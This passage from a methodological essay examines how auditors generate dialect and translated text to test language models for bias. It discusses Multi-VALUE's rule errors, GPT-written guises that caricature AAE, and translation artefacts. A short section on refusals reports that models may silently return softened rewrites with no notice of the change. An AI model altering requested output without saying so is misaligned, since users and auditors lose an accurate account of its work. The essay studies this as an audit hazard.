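Ziems and colleagues also had speakers check whole questions. They ran 7,983 questions from a reading-comprehension test through the program, which changed 1,726 of them for Chicano English and 6,825 for Indian English. The speakers judged 82.7% of the changed Chicano English questions correct, but only 66.1% of the Indian English ones. Most of the individual rules had scored above 95%.

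A sentence is correct only if every change in it is correct. If each change has a probability *p* of being right, and a sentence contains *k* independent changes, then the share of fully correct sentences is

$$p^k$$

If *p* is 0.95, one change leaves 95% of sentences correct, four leave 81%, and eight leave about 66% (0.95⁸). The last figure happens to match the one for Indian English, but it is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that those questions contained eight changes each, and the errors are not really independent, because one bad parse can cause several rules to fail. The formula also fits Chicano English poorly. A short question in that dialect probably contains one or two changes, so the formula predicts that at least 90% will be correct. Some rules may work less well on questions, and the VALUE team had already listed the inverted word order of questions among its difficult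 cases.

Compounding errors are a serious problem for dialect rankings. A dialect with more features differs more from SAE, so it may be harder for a model, but its sentences also contain more of the program's mistakes. In the Multi-VALUE tests, the language model RoBERTa lost 0.3 points on Chicano English, 5.7 on Indian English and 13.0 on Colloquial Singapore English. No Singaporean speaker had checked the text, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point loss came from the dialect and how much from broken sentences. After speakers corrected or removed the faulty changes in the Indian English text, the loss fell from 5.7 to 4.1 points.

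### How the faults appear in the text

Two large studies have used Multi-VALUE and printed some of its output. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote more than 30,000 test questions in six dialects. Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *DIA-HARM*, converted true and false news items into all 50 dialects to test programs that detect disinformation. These examples come from the two papers:

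| Standard text | Program's version | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "can you drive with a beer in texas" | "can y'all drive with a beer in texas" | A plural pronoun replaces a "you" that means anyone |
| "Our democracy is" | "Our democracys are" | One democracy becomes several, with a spelling error |
| "bars are among the higher risk places" | "bars are the higher risk places" | The claim is stronger without "among" |
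| "How can I develop malware" | "How can She in antivirus software develop malware" | "I" has become "She", and a phrase has moved |

The "y'all" rule had a perfect score in validation. Annotators judged whether a change was grammatical, and "can y'all drive" is grammatical. eWAVE describes the feature as a form of the plural "you", but the program also applies it when the text addresses one person or nobody in particular. It changed the opening of an exam question from "You need to construct a 94% confidence interval" to "Y'all gotta construct". Another output is a question about what "y'all" should use to protect "your" eyes.

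Mistakes like these happen because the program applies dialect features without regard to context. A speaker who says "y'all gotta" to friends may well write "you need to" in a statistics exam, but the program inserts features at the same rate in both settings. The resulting text can combine formal content with very informal grammar in a way that few people would write. The number of features can also change how harshly a model judges the writer.

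Parser errors can make a rule change words it should leave alone. The VALUE team warns that a rule that removes possessive endings should not touch a brand name such as Reese's Pieces, but a program that doesn't recognise the name will remove the ending anyway. In one news item, the standard text says that some travel restrictions are harder to enforce than limits on travellers from other countries, but in the Newfoundland English version they "are like more difficult to enforce limits placed travelers other countries". The comparison is lost because "than", "on" and "from" are missing. This is a particular problem for a disinformation test, because the new version keeps the original's true or false label even if the claim has changed.

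Missing vocabulary is harder to spot because the sentence contains no error. Multi-VALUE changes a sentence's grammar but almost none of its words. Ziems and colleagues explain that vocabulary differences do not follow general rules and that many dialects lack the text corpora a program would need to learn them. The output therefore combines dialect grammar with standard words and is likely to sound stiff. Its dialect spellings come from linguists' transcripts of speech and may differ from what speakers write. For example, the speakers who worked on VALUE disliked "dey" for "there are", and some suggested "dey're".

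The last two faults depend on how many features eWAVE lists for a dialect. Harvey and colleagues counted 32 for Chicano English, only one of them pervasive, and 76 for Appalachian English, 19 pervasive. Figures from Lucas and colleagues imply about 141 for urban AAE. Some of this variation is real, since Chicano English is grammatically close to SAE, but some may reflect how thoroughly linguists have documented each dialect.

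When a dialect has few listed features, the program leaves many sentences unchanged. Lucas and colleagues had to discard less than 1% of their Hong Kong English texts but 29% of their Chicano English texts, often because the latter were nearly identical to the originals. An unchanged sentence left in the audit adds a gap of zero to the average, so the model may seem fairer to Chicano English speakers than it is. When a dialect has many listed features, the program tends to make so many changes that the meaning suffers, as in the travel restrictions example.

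### Thirty questions for a shopping assistant

Harvey and colleagues had to deal with both of these faults in their audit of Amazon's Rufus. They used Multi-VALUE to rewrite each of 30 questions that Amazon had published, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?", in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. With the SAE originals, that made 180 prompts. They used each prompt in four formats: as generated, in lower case, without punctuation, and with typing errors as well. They entered all 720 prompts into the Amazon app by hand and recorded whether each answer was unsure or incorrect.

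The researchers thought some of the Appalachian prompts had changed so much that their meaning was lost, so they discarded these and ran the program again. They kept the Chicano prompts that came out unchanged because they thought a speaker of Chicano English could well write them. Both decisions are reasonable, but they affect what the audit could find. An unchanged prompt cannot reveal a difference between dialects, and only the Appalachian prompts were replaced when they had too many changes. AAE, Indian and Singaporean prompts led to significantly more incorrect answers than SAE prompts did. The audit found no such result for Chicano and Appalachian English, but this is weak evidence that Rufus serves their speakers as well as it serves SAE speakers.

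The clearest finding is that Rufus answered questions about a specific product incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases when they contained "is", but in 25 of 36 when "is" was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?" In those failures, it searched for other products instead of answering. Leaving out "is" is common in AAE and Singaporean English, so a customer who writes that way could easily get a list of other jackets instead of washing instructions.

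The difference between 6% and 69% is too large to be due to chance, but the 36 prompts are not 36 separate pieces of evidence, because they are probably nine sentences in four formats each. The prompts may also differ in more than the missing verb. Harvey and colleagues describe them as otherwise identical, but the AAE prompt in their illustration begins "this here jacket".

The audit found a construction that Rufus handles badly, not a reaction to AAE as such. Without "is" or a question mark, "this jacket machine washable" looks like a list of search terms, which may be why Rufus ran a search. SAE speakers also leave out the verb in casual questions, as in "This seat taken?" If one of them typed the same words about the jacket, Rufus would presumably fail in the same way. The harm falls on whoever uses the construction most. For Amazon, this finding is more useful than a general bias score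 because it identifies something the company can fix.

Harvey and colleagues argue that prompts from Multi-VALUE can provide evidence of bias against text written in AAE, but that evidence of bias against Black Americans requires text that people wrote. They also built a rough copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini, which allowed them to run Multi-VALUE several times on each question and test 1,620 prompts. Like Rufus, the copy gave unsure answers more often when the prompt was in a minoritized dialect, so that part of the result does not depend on a single set of random choices.

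### Reading the large studies

Rule-based transformation is attractive because of its scale, but that scale can also make its results look more solid than they are. Pan and colleagues tested three models on multiple-choice questions and report accuracy losses of up to 20%, counting only questions that a model had first answered correctly in SAE. In the most extreme case, a small model, Gemma 2B, lost 21.6 points on these questions in the Singaporean English version of a general knowledge test. Its accuracy over all the test's questions was 34.1% in both varieties.

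The first number is so large because of how the questions were selected. A model that guesses at random among four options will get 25% right in each version. If an auditor keeps only the questions the model guessed correctly the first time, the model will get 75% of those wrong the second time, even if the dialect stays the same. Gemma 2B scored not far above chance on this test, so any rewording, including a paraphrase in SAE, would probably have lowered its score on the selected questions. The auditor therefore needs an SAE paraphrase for comparison.

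Another comparison in the paper also uses mismatched sets of questions. GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% on the whole test in SAE and 65.4% on the Chicano English questions, but the second score covers only the 6,772 questions that the program had changed, which were harder to begin with. Counts elsewhere in the paper show that the model got 66.5% of those same questions right in SAE, so the gap on matching questions is 1.1 points, not 6.1. Across the three tests, its accuracy over all questions was 0.7 to 1.8 points lower in AAE than in SAE. These effects are small, but they would still matter in a service with millions of users.

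The study's evidence is stronger when it changes one feature at a time, which rule-based programs do best. Replacing "there" with "it", as in "is it a difference between", lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the 1,629 questions where the rule applied. Adding "y'all" lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and deleting "is" before a noun lowered it by 1.0. Features can also interact. On questions where three common Singaporean features could all be applied, the separate losses add up to 1.2 points, but applying all three together lowered accuracy by 2.0. Reading the output is worthwhile even for single-feature tests, because the program also added "gotta" to the exam question meant to test "y'all", so a wrong answer might come from either.

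Lucas and colleagues ran a larger test, with 194,960 texts and 16 detectors. Nine of the ten detectors they had trained on SAE did worse on dialect versions of human-written texts, losing between 1.4 and 3.6 points on a score that combines false alarms and missed cases. The team calls these texts "human-written dialectal content", but Multi-VALUE produced all of the dialect from standard originals written by people.

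The paper's own quality check gives some reason to doubt the transformations. A language model listed the changes in each text and compared them with eWAVE. It matched only about 20% of the changes in the human-written texts to a valid feature, and about 10% in the AI-written texts, though the model may be a poor judge of dialect grammar. The paper also cites a rate of over 95% acceptability among native speakers for Multi-VALUE. That figure applies to most of the 92 rules that were scored, in the ten dialects that had annotators, not to whole texts in 50 dialects. Having speakers of the dialects read a few hundred texts would do more to establish whether the transformations are valid than another automatic score.

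The researchers acknowledge that rules only approximate a dialect. Pan and colleagues concede that the fixed probabilities may not match a real speaker's habits, that people may type their dialect differently or make other errors, and that the results may not carry over to newer or larger models. Lucas and colleagues concede that the program may miss much of how people converse, and that nobody has yet collected disinformation that people wrote in these dialects.

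Ziems and colleagues regard a model's score on rule-generated text as a lower bound on its performance with real speakers, because the text may contain more dialect features than people use. Lucas and colleagues argue instead that detectors will probably do worse on real dialect, because it also differs in vocabulary and conversational habits. Both arguments are plausible, and which effect is larger probably depends on the dialect and the task. An auditor shouldn't call the score a bound in either direction until someone has compared the generated text with speakers' own writing for that dialect and task.

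For most audits, it is better to apply a few features that speakers are known to use in writing than a whole dialect at the default settings. The auditor can apply each feature separately, then test a small number of combinations. Speakers of the dialect should compare complete transformed sentences with the originals and judge both meaning and grammar. The report should give the number of changes per sentence and show the results for unchanged sentences separately. An auditor who discards and regenerates bad outputs has to apply the same rule to every dialect and should report how many outputs were discarded.

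## Dialect written by language models

A rule-based program puts "y'all" into an exam question because it ignores the setting. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence, choose words that suit the grammar, and handle constructions that no programmer foresaw. Given only an instruction, it will attempt any dialect. But nobody knows in advance what it will change. It may add slang, drop a detail, or write the dialect as outsiders imagine it.

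Auditors can give the model a plain instruction, add examples to the prompt, or make it apply linguists' rules one at a time.

### A plain instruction

The auditor gives a language model a text and asks it to rewrite the text in a named dialect without changing the meaning. The result depends on what the model learned about the dialect in training.

In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) began a longer procedure by prompting models to change only vocabulary and spelling, and to use genuine variation instead of exaggerated stereotypes. The models did this fairly well, but they changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", and gave British spellings to Philippine English, which uses American ones. Grammar was harder, and even the strongest models tested tended to slip back into standard grammar although the prompt told them not to.

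Speakers therefore have to check the output, as they did for Abdullah and Orji's Nigerian statements.

### Examples in the prompt: EnDive

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 existing tests of reading, logic, mathematics and programming in African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Colloquial Singapore English. The prompt for each dialect contained three example sentences from eWAVE, the linguists' database that Multi-VALUE is based on, followed by an instruction to rewrite the text. It contained no instruction to preserve the meaning or the register.

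The examples probably taught the model less than the design suggests. The three Jamaican examples are in standard English, but GPT-4o still produced Jamaican Patois, such as "All di people dem weh live inna Lawton Park". It must have relied on what it had already learned about how Jamaicans write, so for Jamaican English the method amounted to asking for the dialect without giving examples.

The team then discarded rewrites that scored above 0.7 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that reaches 1 when two texts are identical. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, this removed 60% of the Indian English versions and 0.4% of the Jamaican ones. The filter makes sense for building a difficult test, but it is harmful in an audit because it keeps the more heavily altered versions and discards those with few dialect features, which may be just what a speaker would type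 to a chatbot.

Filtering can also leave very few items. Only 26 of 164 programming problems remained in the AAE version. Llama 3 8B's standard English score on this test, 83.54%, equals 137 out of 164, so the paper compares a score on all the problems with a score on 26 of them.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its largest loss in AAE came on questions about what a pronoun refers to. It scored 88.6% on the standard versions and 60.5% on the AAE ones, while on BoolQ it fell only from 91.8% to 88.3%. Each pronoun question asks about two exact phrases in the text. If the AAE rewrite changed or dropped either phrase, the question no longer works, so someone would have to read the items before attributing the 28-point drop to dialect.

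Native speakers rated 120 randomly chosen rewrites from 1 to 7 for meaning, fluency and formality. The averages for the five dialects ran from 6.02 to 6.62, and AAE scored 6.28 on all three measures. The ratings are high, but the speakers saw only EnDive's output. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 judged the comparison with Multi-VALUE, and they preferred EnDive in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the test and the dialect. GPT-4o was judging its own writing, but the other two models agreed with it, so self-preference cannot be the whole explanation. All three may still make the same mistakes about a dialect. Oh and colleagues tested models as judges of dialect writing and found them unreliable.

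EnDive's printed samples are easier to read than Multi-VALUE's. Multi-VALUE produced "All young teenage girls at attends musics festival frequently big fans of pop bands", while EnDive's GPT-4o version describes girls "who be hittin' up music festivals all the time", with habitual "be" used correctly. But GPT-4o also changes more than grammar. It turned "friends" into "homies" in a Chicano English maths problem, and dollars into rupees and paise in an Indian English one. The answer to the second problem is still six ounces, so the marking is unaffected, but the writer now seems to live in India. In matched-guise probing, a model could react to the rupees and ignore the grammar.

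### Models that follow linguists' rules

*Trans-EnV*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, gave the model much less freedom. It covered 18 dialects, including AAE, and 20 kinds of learner English. For each dialect, it used the features that eWAVE gives its highest rating. GPT-4 wrote a guideline for every feature, explaining how to check whether a sentence contains a construction the feature applies to and how to change it. Google's Gemma 2 27B then applied the features one at a time in random order. After each change, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B compared the new sentence with the old one, and the program dropped the change if Llama found a difference in meaning.

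The dialect versions averaged 1.4 to 3.2 features per item, depending on the test, and 8% to 37% of the items did not change.

Three graduate students who had done well on a grammar test checked 150 sentences from six candidate writer models. At least two of the three judged that 132 of the sentences (88%) followed the guideline and kept the meaning, including 23 of the 25 that Gemma 2 wrote. The team chose the students for their knowledge of grammar, not as speakers of the dialects, and did not ask them whether a speaker would write such sentences.

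The meaning check was also leaky. Human annotators confirmed 83.6% of the changes Llama had accepted, so about one in six altered the meaning. If a text contains two accepted changes and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is

$$1 - 0.836^2 \approx 0.30$$

In one of the paper's learner English examples, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert".

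DialectLLM, first released as MDial, involves native speakers much earlier. It covers nine national varieties, including Irish, Nigerian and Philippine English, but not AAE. The team hired one native linguist for some varieties and three native speakers or linguists for others. These annotators rated how common each eWAVE feature is today, and their ratings matched eWAVE's for only 34% of features. They also rated lists of words and spellings, which eWAVE does not cover. The program then selects features at random, using the same percentages as Multi-VALUE, and a model applies the grammatical features one at a time.

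The linguists still found the first dialogues too extreme or wrong. One rule allowed any plural form of "you", so the model wrote "y'all" where the dialect has "youse". Oh and colleagues rewrote the guidelines with the linguists until such errors became rarer.

The annotators also marked which features a chatbot should use in its own replies, excluding up to 90% of the features for some dialects. DialectLLM therefore has one set of features for users and a smaller one for chatbots. An auditor needs the user set because a guise is supposed to come from a person.

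For the evaluation, three other native speakers in each of six dialects compared 120 conversations with Trans-EnV's versions. They preferred DialectLLM in 98.8% of comparisons. The instructions told them to pick the less bad version if both were bad, so this ranks the two tools without showing that the better one sounds natural. The paper also prints one chatbot reply about a road trip in several Australian English versions:

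| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Standard | "your best bet for authentic, home-cooked meals" |
| Multi-VALUE | "your most good bet authentic, home-cooked meals" |
| Trans-EnV | "your, like, goodest bet for authentic, home-cooked meals, but" |
| DialectLLM, user features | "your most best bet for, like, authentic, home-cooked meals" |

DialectLLM's sentence is the only coherent dialect version, but few Australians seem likely to type "most best bet". A better sign that its features overlap with real usage is that, after training on DialectLLM's dialogues, a small model identified the national variety of real conversations and letters 58.3% of the time, up from 38.9%.

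### Too little dialect or too much

Models make opposite mistakes depending on whether a prompt asks for dialect. When it doesn't, they mostly avoid dialect. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted ten distinctive features per variety. The AAE messages contained 63 instances of AAE features, and the replies contained 2. The SAE messages contained 295 instances of SAE features, and the replies contained 230.

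The pattern persists in later models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini continue 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. Both models used less AAE than the speakers did. Gemini used the least when it reasoned before answering, although in that mode it was by far the best at recognising AAE features.

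When a prompt asks for dialect, models tend to exaggerate it. Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the style and tone of each message, and native speakers rated the replies on five-point scales. GPT-3.5's imitations scored 9% higher for stereotyping than its ordinary replies. GPT-4's imitations scored 18% higher than GPT-3.5's, though GPT-4 understood the messages better. One Singaporean rater complained of "super exaggerated Singlish".

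This is indirect evidence about guises, because the raters judged the content of a reply as well as its dialect. GPT-4's increase was also larger for standard American and British English (39%) than for the other varieties (14%), so the tendency to caricature is not limited to stigmatised dialects.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American raters judged whether texts read like something a Black American would say. Passages from real AAE interviews averaged 0.39, and GPT's continuations averaged 1.01. Real tweets averaged −0.30, meaning that raters on average disagreed that they read this way, though they agreed that the models' versions did. The raters thus found the machine text more typical of Black Americans than the human text. For mainstream American English, ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly. Some real tweets may have contained little AAE, but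 a model that imitates a group from the outside would also produce this pattern. Harvey and colleagues give such imitation as one of their reasons for not using language models to write dialect.

Text written by a language model can underuse the grammar of African American English (AAE) and still caricature its speakers, so a count of grammatical features can miss the caricature. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma, Llama and GPT models underused AAE grammar while keeping stereotyped associations about people's upbringing. The models also wrote in an overly positive tone that could make speakers seem melodramatic.

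Real conversation also has a lower density of dialect features than many generated sentences. De Timmerman and colleagues had a linguist look for five well-known AAE features in their 100 five-turn excerpts, and 37 contained none. By contrast, EnDive's sentence about music festivals has habitual "be", "is" with a plural subject, a dropped "g" and two pieces of slang.

Newer models are better at understanding and recognising dialect, but there is little sign that they write it better. GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5 on stereotyping, and the 2026 tests found too little dialect in the models' writing. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini are small models from April 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. An auditor who wants to use a stronger model has to test its writing first.

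### When a model reacts to its own caricature

A language model learns a dialect from its speakers, but also from novelists, comedians and people who mock it. Later work by Deas and colleagues, which De Timmerman and colleagues cite, found that the AAE in training data is often performative and includes too little ordinary spoken dialogue. If a model writes an AAE guise based on this material and then rates the supposed writer, it may give a harsh rating because it associates the style with the mockery in its training data. The auditor would record a prejudice against AAE speakers, even though the model was responding to its own caricature of AAE.

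Model-written dialect could also lead an audit to understate the harm. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, so a guise it wrote may have lower perplexity than real AAE. That would shrink any penalty for unfamiliar text.

EnDive is an obvious case for concern because GPT-4o wrote the texts, scored their fluency, helped to compare them with Multi-VALUE's and was then tested on them. The results show no clear advantage for GPT-4o. On the AAE version of BoolQ, it lost 3.4 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3.9 and DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.9. In Trans-EnV, Llama 3.3 decided which changes to accept and was also one of the seven models tested. On the dialect versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lost 2.0 points, five other models lost between 1.7 and 2.3, and one gained 0.5. These results are mildly reassuring for questions with a right answer, but they provide little evidence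 about matched-guise probing, where the auditor is trying to measure the stereotypes themselves.

An auditor can test for the problem by having two models, A and B, each write a full set of guises and judge both sets. Let $G_{AB}$ be the gap when A writes and B judges. The extra reaction to a model's own writing is

$$S = \frac{(G_{AA} + G_{BB}) - (G_{AB} + G_{BA})}{2}$$

If the models show gaps of 9 and 8 points on their own guises and 6 and 5 on each other's, *S* is 3 points. If A generally writes harsher guises, or B is the more biased judge, both brackets rise equally and *S* does not change.

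An *S* of zero does not rule out a shared caricature, because models from different companies learn from much of the same web text. Using a writer from another model family, or several writers, removes the quirks of one model but leaves the stereotypes that models share, which only speakers of the dialect can catch. The auditor should mix the generated guises with real messages from speakers and hide which is which, so that the ratings have a baseline. The instructions can borrow from the guidelines in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which warn raters about text that piles up features "in a way a real speaker would not" or reads like mockery. Raters must also be able to reject a guise, and the auditor should report rejection rates by dialect and by writer.

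### Refusals and softened texts

Developers train commercial models to avoid offensive output, so a model may refuse to rewrite a threat or an insult, or may return a milder version with no notice of the change. Refusals show up as missing data, but softened text is harder to detect. It makes the dialect writer sound more polite than the SAE writer, which can hide a real bias. The 2026 study of Gemma, Llama and GPT found an overly positive tone in the models' output, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

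Refusals also distort comparisons between dialects if they are more common in one than in another. If 200 of 1,000 complaints contain swearing, and the model refuses to rewrite 80 of those in AAE but only 10 in Irish English, swearing remains in 13% of the AAE set and 19% of the Irish set. EnDive, Trans-EnV and DialectLLM mainly rewrote test questions and everyday conversations, so they provide little evidence of how often models refuse to rewrite angry or abusive messages.

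Filters cause the same imbalance. EnDive's similarity filter left about 400 Indian English BoolQ questions and 996 Jamaican ones. Lee and colleagues dropped questions, including some on professional law, when the model could not simplify their vocabulary enough for learners.

The auditor should log every refusal and compare dialects only on items that have a version in all of them. Counting swear words and insults in both versions of each item will catch much of the model's softening of the language. If the refused items matter to the audit, as they would for a system that moderates abuse, people have to write those pairs.

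### Rules or models

Harvey and colleagues prefer Multi-VALUE to language models because its makers based it on linguistic data and validated it with speakers. They are right that language models exaggerate, but rules do too. DialectLLM's linguists disagreed with most of eWAVE's ratings and found that applying its rules directly produced overdone and dated text, such as "thou", which Irish annotators called archaic. Multi-VALUE's clearest advantages are that the auditor can trace each change to a rule and that it shares no stereotypes with the model under audit.

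Gupta and colleagues argue that rules fail to capture authentic syntax. They mistakenly describe Multi-VALUE as a system of "lexical substitutions", though its rules change grammar. Their criticism of its output is sounder. Multi-VALUE completed all the AAE rewrites but only 36% to 42% of the BoolQ items in the other four dialects, and many of the printed sentences are broken. The rules often fail, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o's version is authentic, since no speaker compared the two.

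DialectLLM combines rules with a model and has the strongest human evidence of the three, but the reason for its success is less clear. Compared with Trans-EnV, it uses better rules, adds dialect vocabulary and spelling, and makes far fewer grammatical changes. Speakers may have preferred it largely because it left more of the standard text intact, since an almost unchanged text would also seem natural. The evaluation did not include a comparison with speakers' own messages, which would settle the question.

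Rules are better for auditing particular features, because the auditor has to know exactly what changed. If the audit concerns how a service treats speakers and their own messages are unavailable, restricting a model to features that speakers have approved is more promising than letting it rewrite freely or use the full eWAVE list. An auditor of AAE would first have to commission speaker ratings, because DialectLLM's ratings do not cover it.

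## Machine translation between languages

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) introduces an audit of moral judgements with a story about wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict he has dated for six months. A language model condemned the parents when given the story in English but supported them when given a Chinese translation. Like Lambert's French and English recordings, the audit relies on the two versions telling the same story.

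The quality of a machine-generated pair is harder to check between languages than between dialects. An auditor can list the edits between an African American English sentence and its Standard American English version because the two share most of their words. A Chinese translation shares almost no words with its English source, so only a bilingual reader can tell whether each word was well chosen.

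### Four ways to make the second version

Machine translation is the cheapest way to produce translation pairs. Translating a thousand 100-word requests costs a few dollars per language and takes minutes. For most languages, auditors have little else to start from. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, count fewer than 30 languages with comprehensive tests that did not come from machine translation. The risk is that errors go unnoticed. If a language model does the translating, the auditor may also be testing that model on its own writing. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, used Google Translate partly for this reason when they translated MMLU, a general knowledge test, into 41 languages.

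In *post-editing*, a person corrects the machine's translation. Singh and colleagues hired professionals for Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish and recruited volunteers for eleven other languages. The professionals changed 38.5% of the items they were given to review, and the volunteers changed 17.7%. The team attributes this difference to time and resources rather than to better machine translation in the volunteers' languages. A low edit rate is therefore poor evidence of quality, since a reviewer may leave a sentence unedited because it is correct or because they are short of time. Post-editors also tend to keep the machine's sentence structure if it is grammatical, even if they would not have written it that way themselves.

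*Professional translation* from scratch avoids this. At an assumed 12 cents a word, translating the same thousand requests costs $12,000 per language. Professionals make fewer errors of meaning, but they usually write tidy prose, so an angry, misspelt complaint may come out calm and correctly spelt unless the instructions tell them to keep the tone and mistakes.

In *separate authoring*, the auditor gives native speakers in each country a list of facts, such as an income, a debt and the reason for a loan, and asks them to write the request as they normally would, without translating anything. This allows for local conventions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), for example, used 60 résumés in the format of the *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese form, instead of translating American ones. But the auditor has to pay and supervise writers in every language, and the texts don't match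 sentence by sentence. A difference between languages could also come from a difference between writers, so each language needs many writers.

How well a translated test substitutes for one written locally depends on the subject. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings agreed closely when the local test covered a similar school curriculum (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) and much less when it covered facts about Sweden (0.51). The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of the drop. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) collected 500 locally relevant questions in each of 31 languages. Scores on these questions and on questions translated from English could differ by more than 20 points, even for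 the best models.

This suggests that a loan application consisting mostly of figures can be translated for an audit with fairly little loss. A complaint about a landlord is riskier to translate because tenancy law, deposits and the proper place to complain differ between countries, and even a perfect Spanish translation of a Chicago tenant's complaint still describes renting in Chicago.

### What changes on the way

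Translated text has recognisable features, which linguists call *translationese*. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) lists four: simpler wording, making implicit things explicit, conforming to the norms of the target language, and interference from the source language. For example, "Rent's due Friday and I'm short" may become the Spanish equivalent of "The rent is due on Friday and I do not have enough money", which states the same facts but makes the writer sound more deliberate. In most audits, only the translated guise has these features, because the English text is the original.

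Translating into many languages also requires choosing a level of formality. English "you" can become the informal *tú* or the formal *usted* in Spanish, so "Can you tell me if I qualify?" becomes "¿Puedes decirme…?" or "¿Puede decirme…?", and neither matches the English exactly. This choice can affect the result. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often when they were written in formal rather than casual English, with the applicants' finances unchanged. Its explanations mentioned the tone in only 2.4% of cases. Always using *usted* could therefore hide a penalty for Spanish, while always using *tú* could create one. The auditor should use the form that customers use with the service, or produce both versions and report both results.

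Grammatical gender can reveal the writer's sex where the English does not. "I'm married and self-employed" could be written by a man or a woman, but in Spanish a man would write "casado" and "autónomo", and a woman "casada" and "autónoma". Translation systems often default to the masculine, so the auditor may end up comparing English writers of unknown sex with Spanish men. In a hiring audit, this could look like a language penalty if the model favours women, as all five models did in the study of Japanese résumés. *RealityTest* (2026), which translated survey materials for human participants, used special instructions about gender for Spanish, French and Hindi. An auditor can also make a masculine and a feminine version of each text, with matching English versions that state the writer's sex.

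Grammatical gender in a translation can reveal the answer to a test question. For example, a question might give the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small" and ask what is too small. In Spanish, "small" becomes the feminine "pequeña", which agrees with the suitcase (*la maleta*) but not the trophy (*el trofeo*), so a model can answer from the ending alone. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports that its improved translations raised scores most on Winogrande, a test made of such puzzles, partly because they removed these clues and kept each question consistent with its answers.

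Idioms and everyday details cause a different problem, because a good translator changes them on purpose. Li and colleagues told their translating models to write naturally and adapt to the culture where appropriate. In the Chinese versions, YouTube became Xiaohongshu (a Chinese social network), a text message became a WeChat link, and a "frenemy" became a "plastic sister". These are sensible equivalents. But where one writer said that her sister-in-law "lives at home" while the writer's mother-in-law pays many of her bills, the translation said that the sister-in-law was "lying flat" at home, which is Chinese slang for giving up on effort. This makes her sound lazier, a serious change in a test of moral judgement.

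Literal translation can cause problems with names and money. If a loan applicant called Emily Walker keeps her name in the Spanish version, she is now probably a foreigner or a bilingual American. If she becomes María Pérez, the new name may affect the model's response. An income of "$3,000 a month" can be wrong if left unchanged in a Mexican version, because the same sign stands for pesos there, and 3,000 pesos is less than 200 US dollars. It is safer to write "US dollars" in both versions and use names common in both languages.

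Many audits ask the model to answer on a scale, and the scale's labels need translating too. "Strongly agree" is often "muy de acuerdo" in Spanish, but some questionnaires use "totalmente de acuerdo", which means "totally agree" and is harder to endorse. This difference in wording alone could lead a model to choose the top label in English and the one below it in Spanish. The error recurs in every question, so adding questions does not average it out.

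Checking a sample of the translations is common, but it is not enough for answer labels. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) machine-translated psychological scales from English into seven languages and had two people check a sample of the output. *Mind the Gap* (2026), an audit against Asian opinion surveys, used interviews conducted in local languages, but the published data had the questions and answers only in English, so they had to be translated back. Annotators who worked on the same items agreed well (0.82, where 1 is perfect), but the new labels may still differ in strength from those used in the interviews. If an official version exists, auditors should use it. Otherwise, they can ask for a yes-or-no decision, or have bilingual speakers rate each label's strength from 0 to 100 and choose labels whose ratings match across languages.

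All these problems tend to be worse in languages with little training data. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found an Icelandic version of an American school science test that was only half translated and used the wrong word for "protist", a type of single-celled organism. The paper calls unverified machine translation questionable, especially for languages like Icelandic. *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, by Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues, found errors in both French and Telugu test sets, so test sets in languages with more training data need checking too.

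Translation quality that differs between languages is a bigger problem for an audit than quality that is equally poor in all of them, because the errors then vary with the group under study. Suppose a translator garbles 5% of Spanish requests and 25% of Yoruba requests, and each garbled request is 20 percentage points less likely to be approved. Approval falls by 1 point in Spanish and 5 in Yoruba, so the audit would show a 4-point penalty for Yoruba speakers relative to Spanish speakers even if the model had no preference between them.

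### Evidence that translation moves the score

Artetxe and colleagues studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For XNLI, the standard multilingual test, professionals translated the two sentences of each English item separately, so a word that both sentences shared could become two different words in Spanish. Models treat shared words as a sign that one sentence implies the other. XLM-R, a multilingual model trained for the task on English data, answered "implies" for 32.4% of English items but 27.0% on average in the other languages. The correct share was 33.3% in every language.

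To find out whether the model was worse in other languages or only on translated text, they had native speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish and then had these translated into English. XLM-R's accuracy was:

| Test set | English | Spanish |
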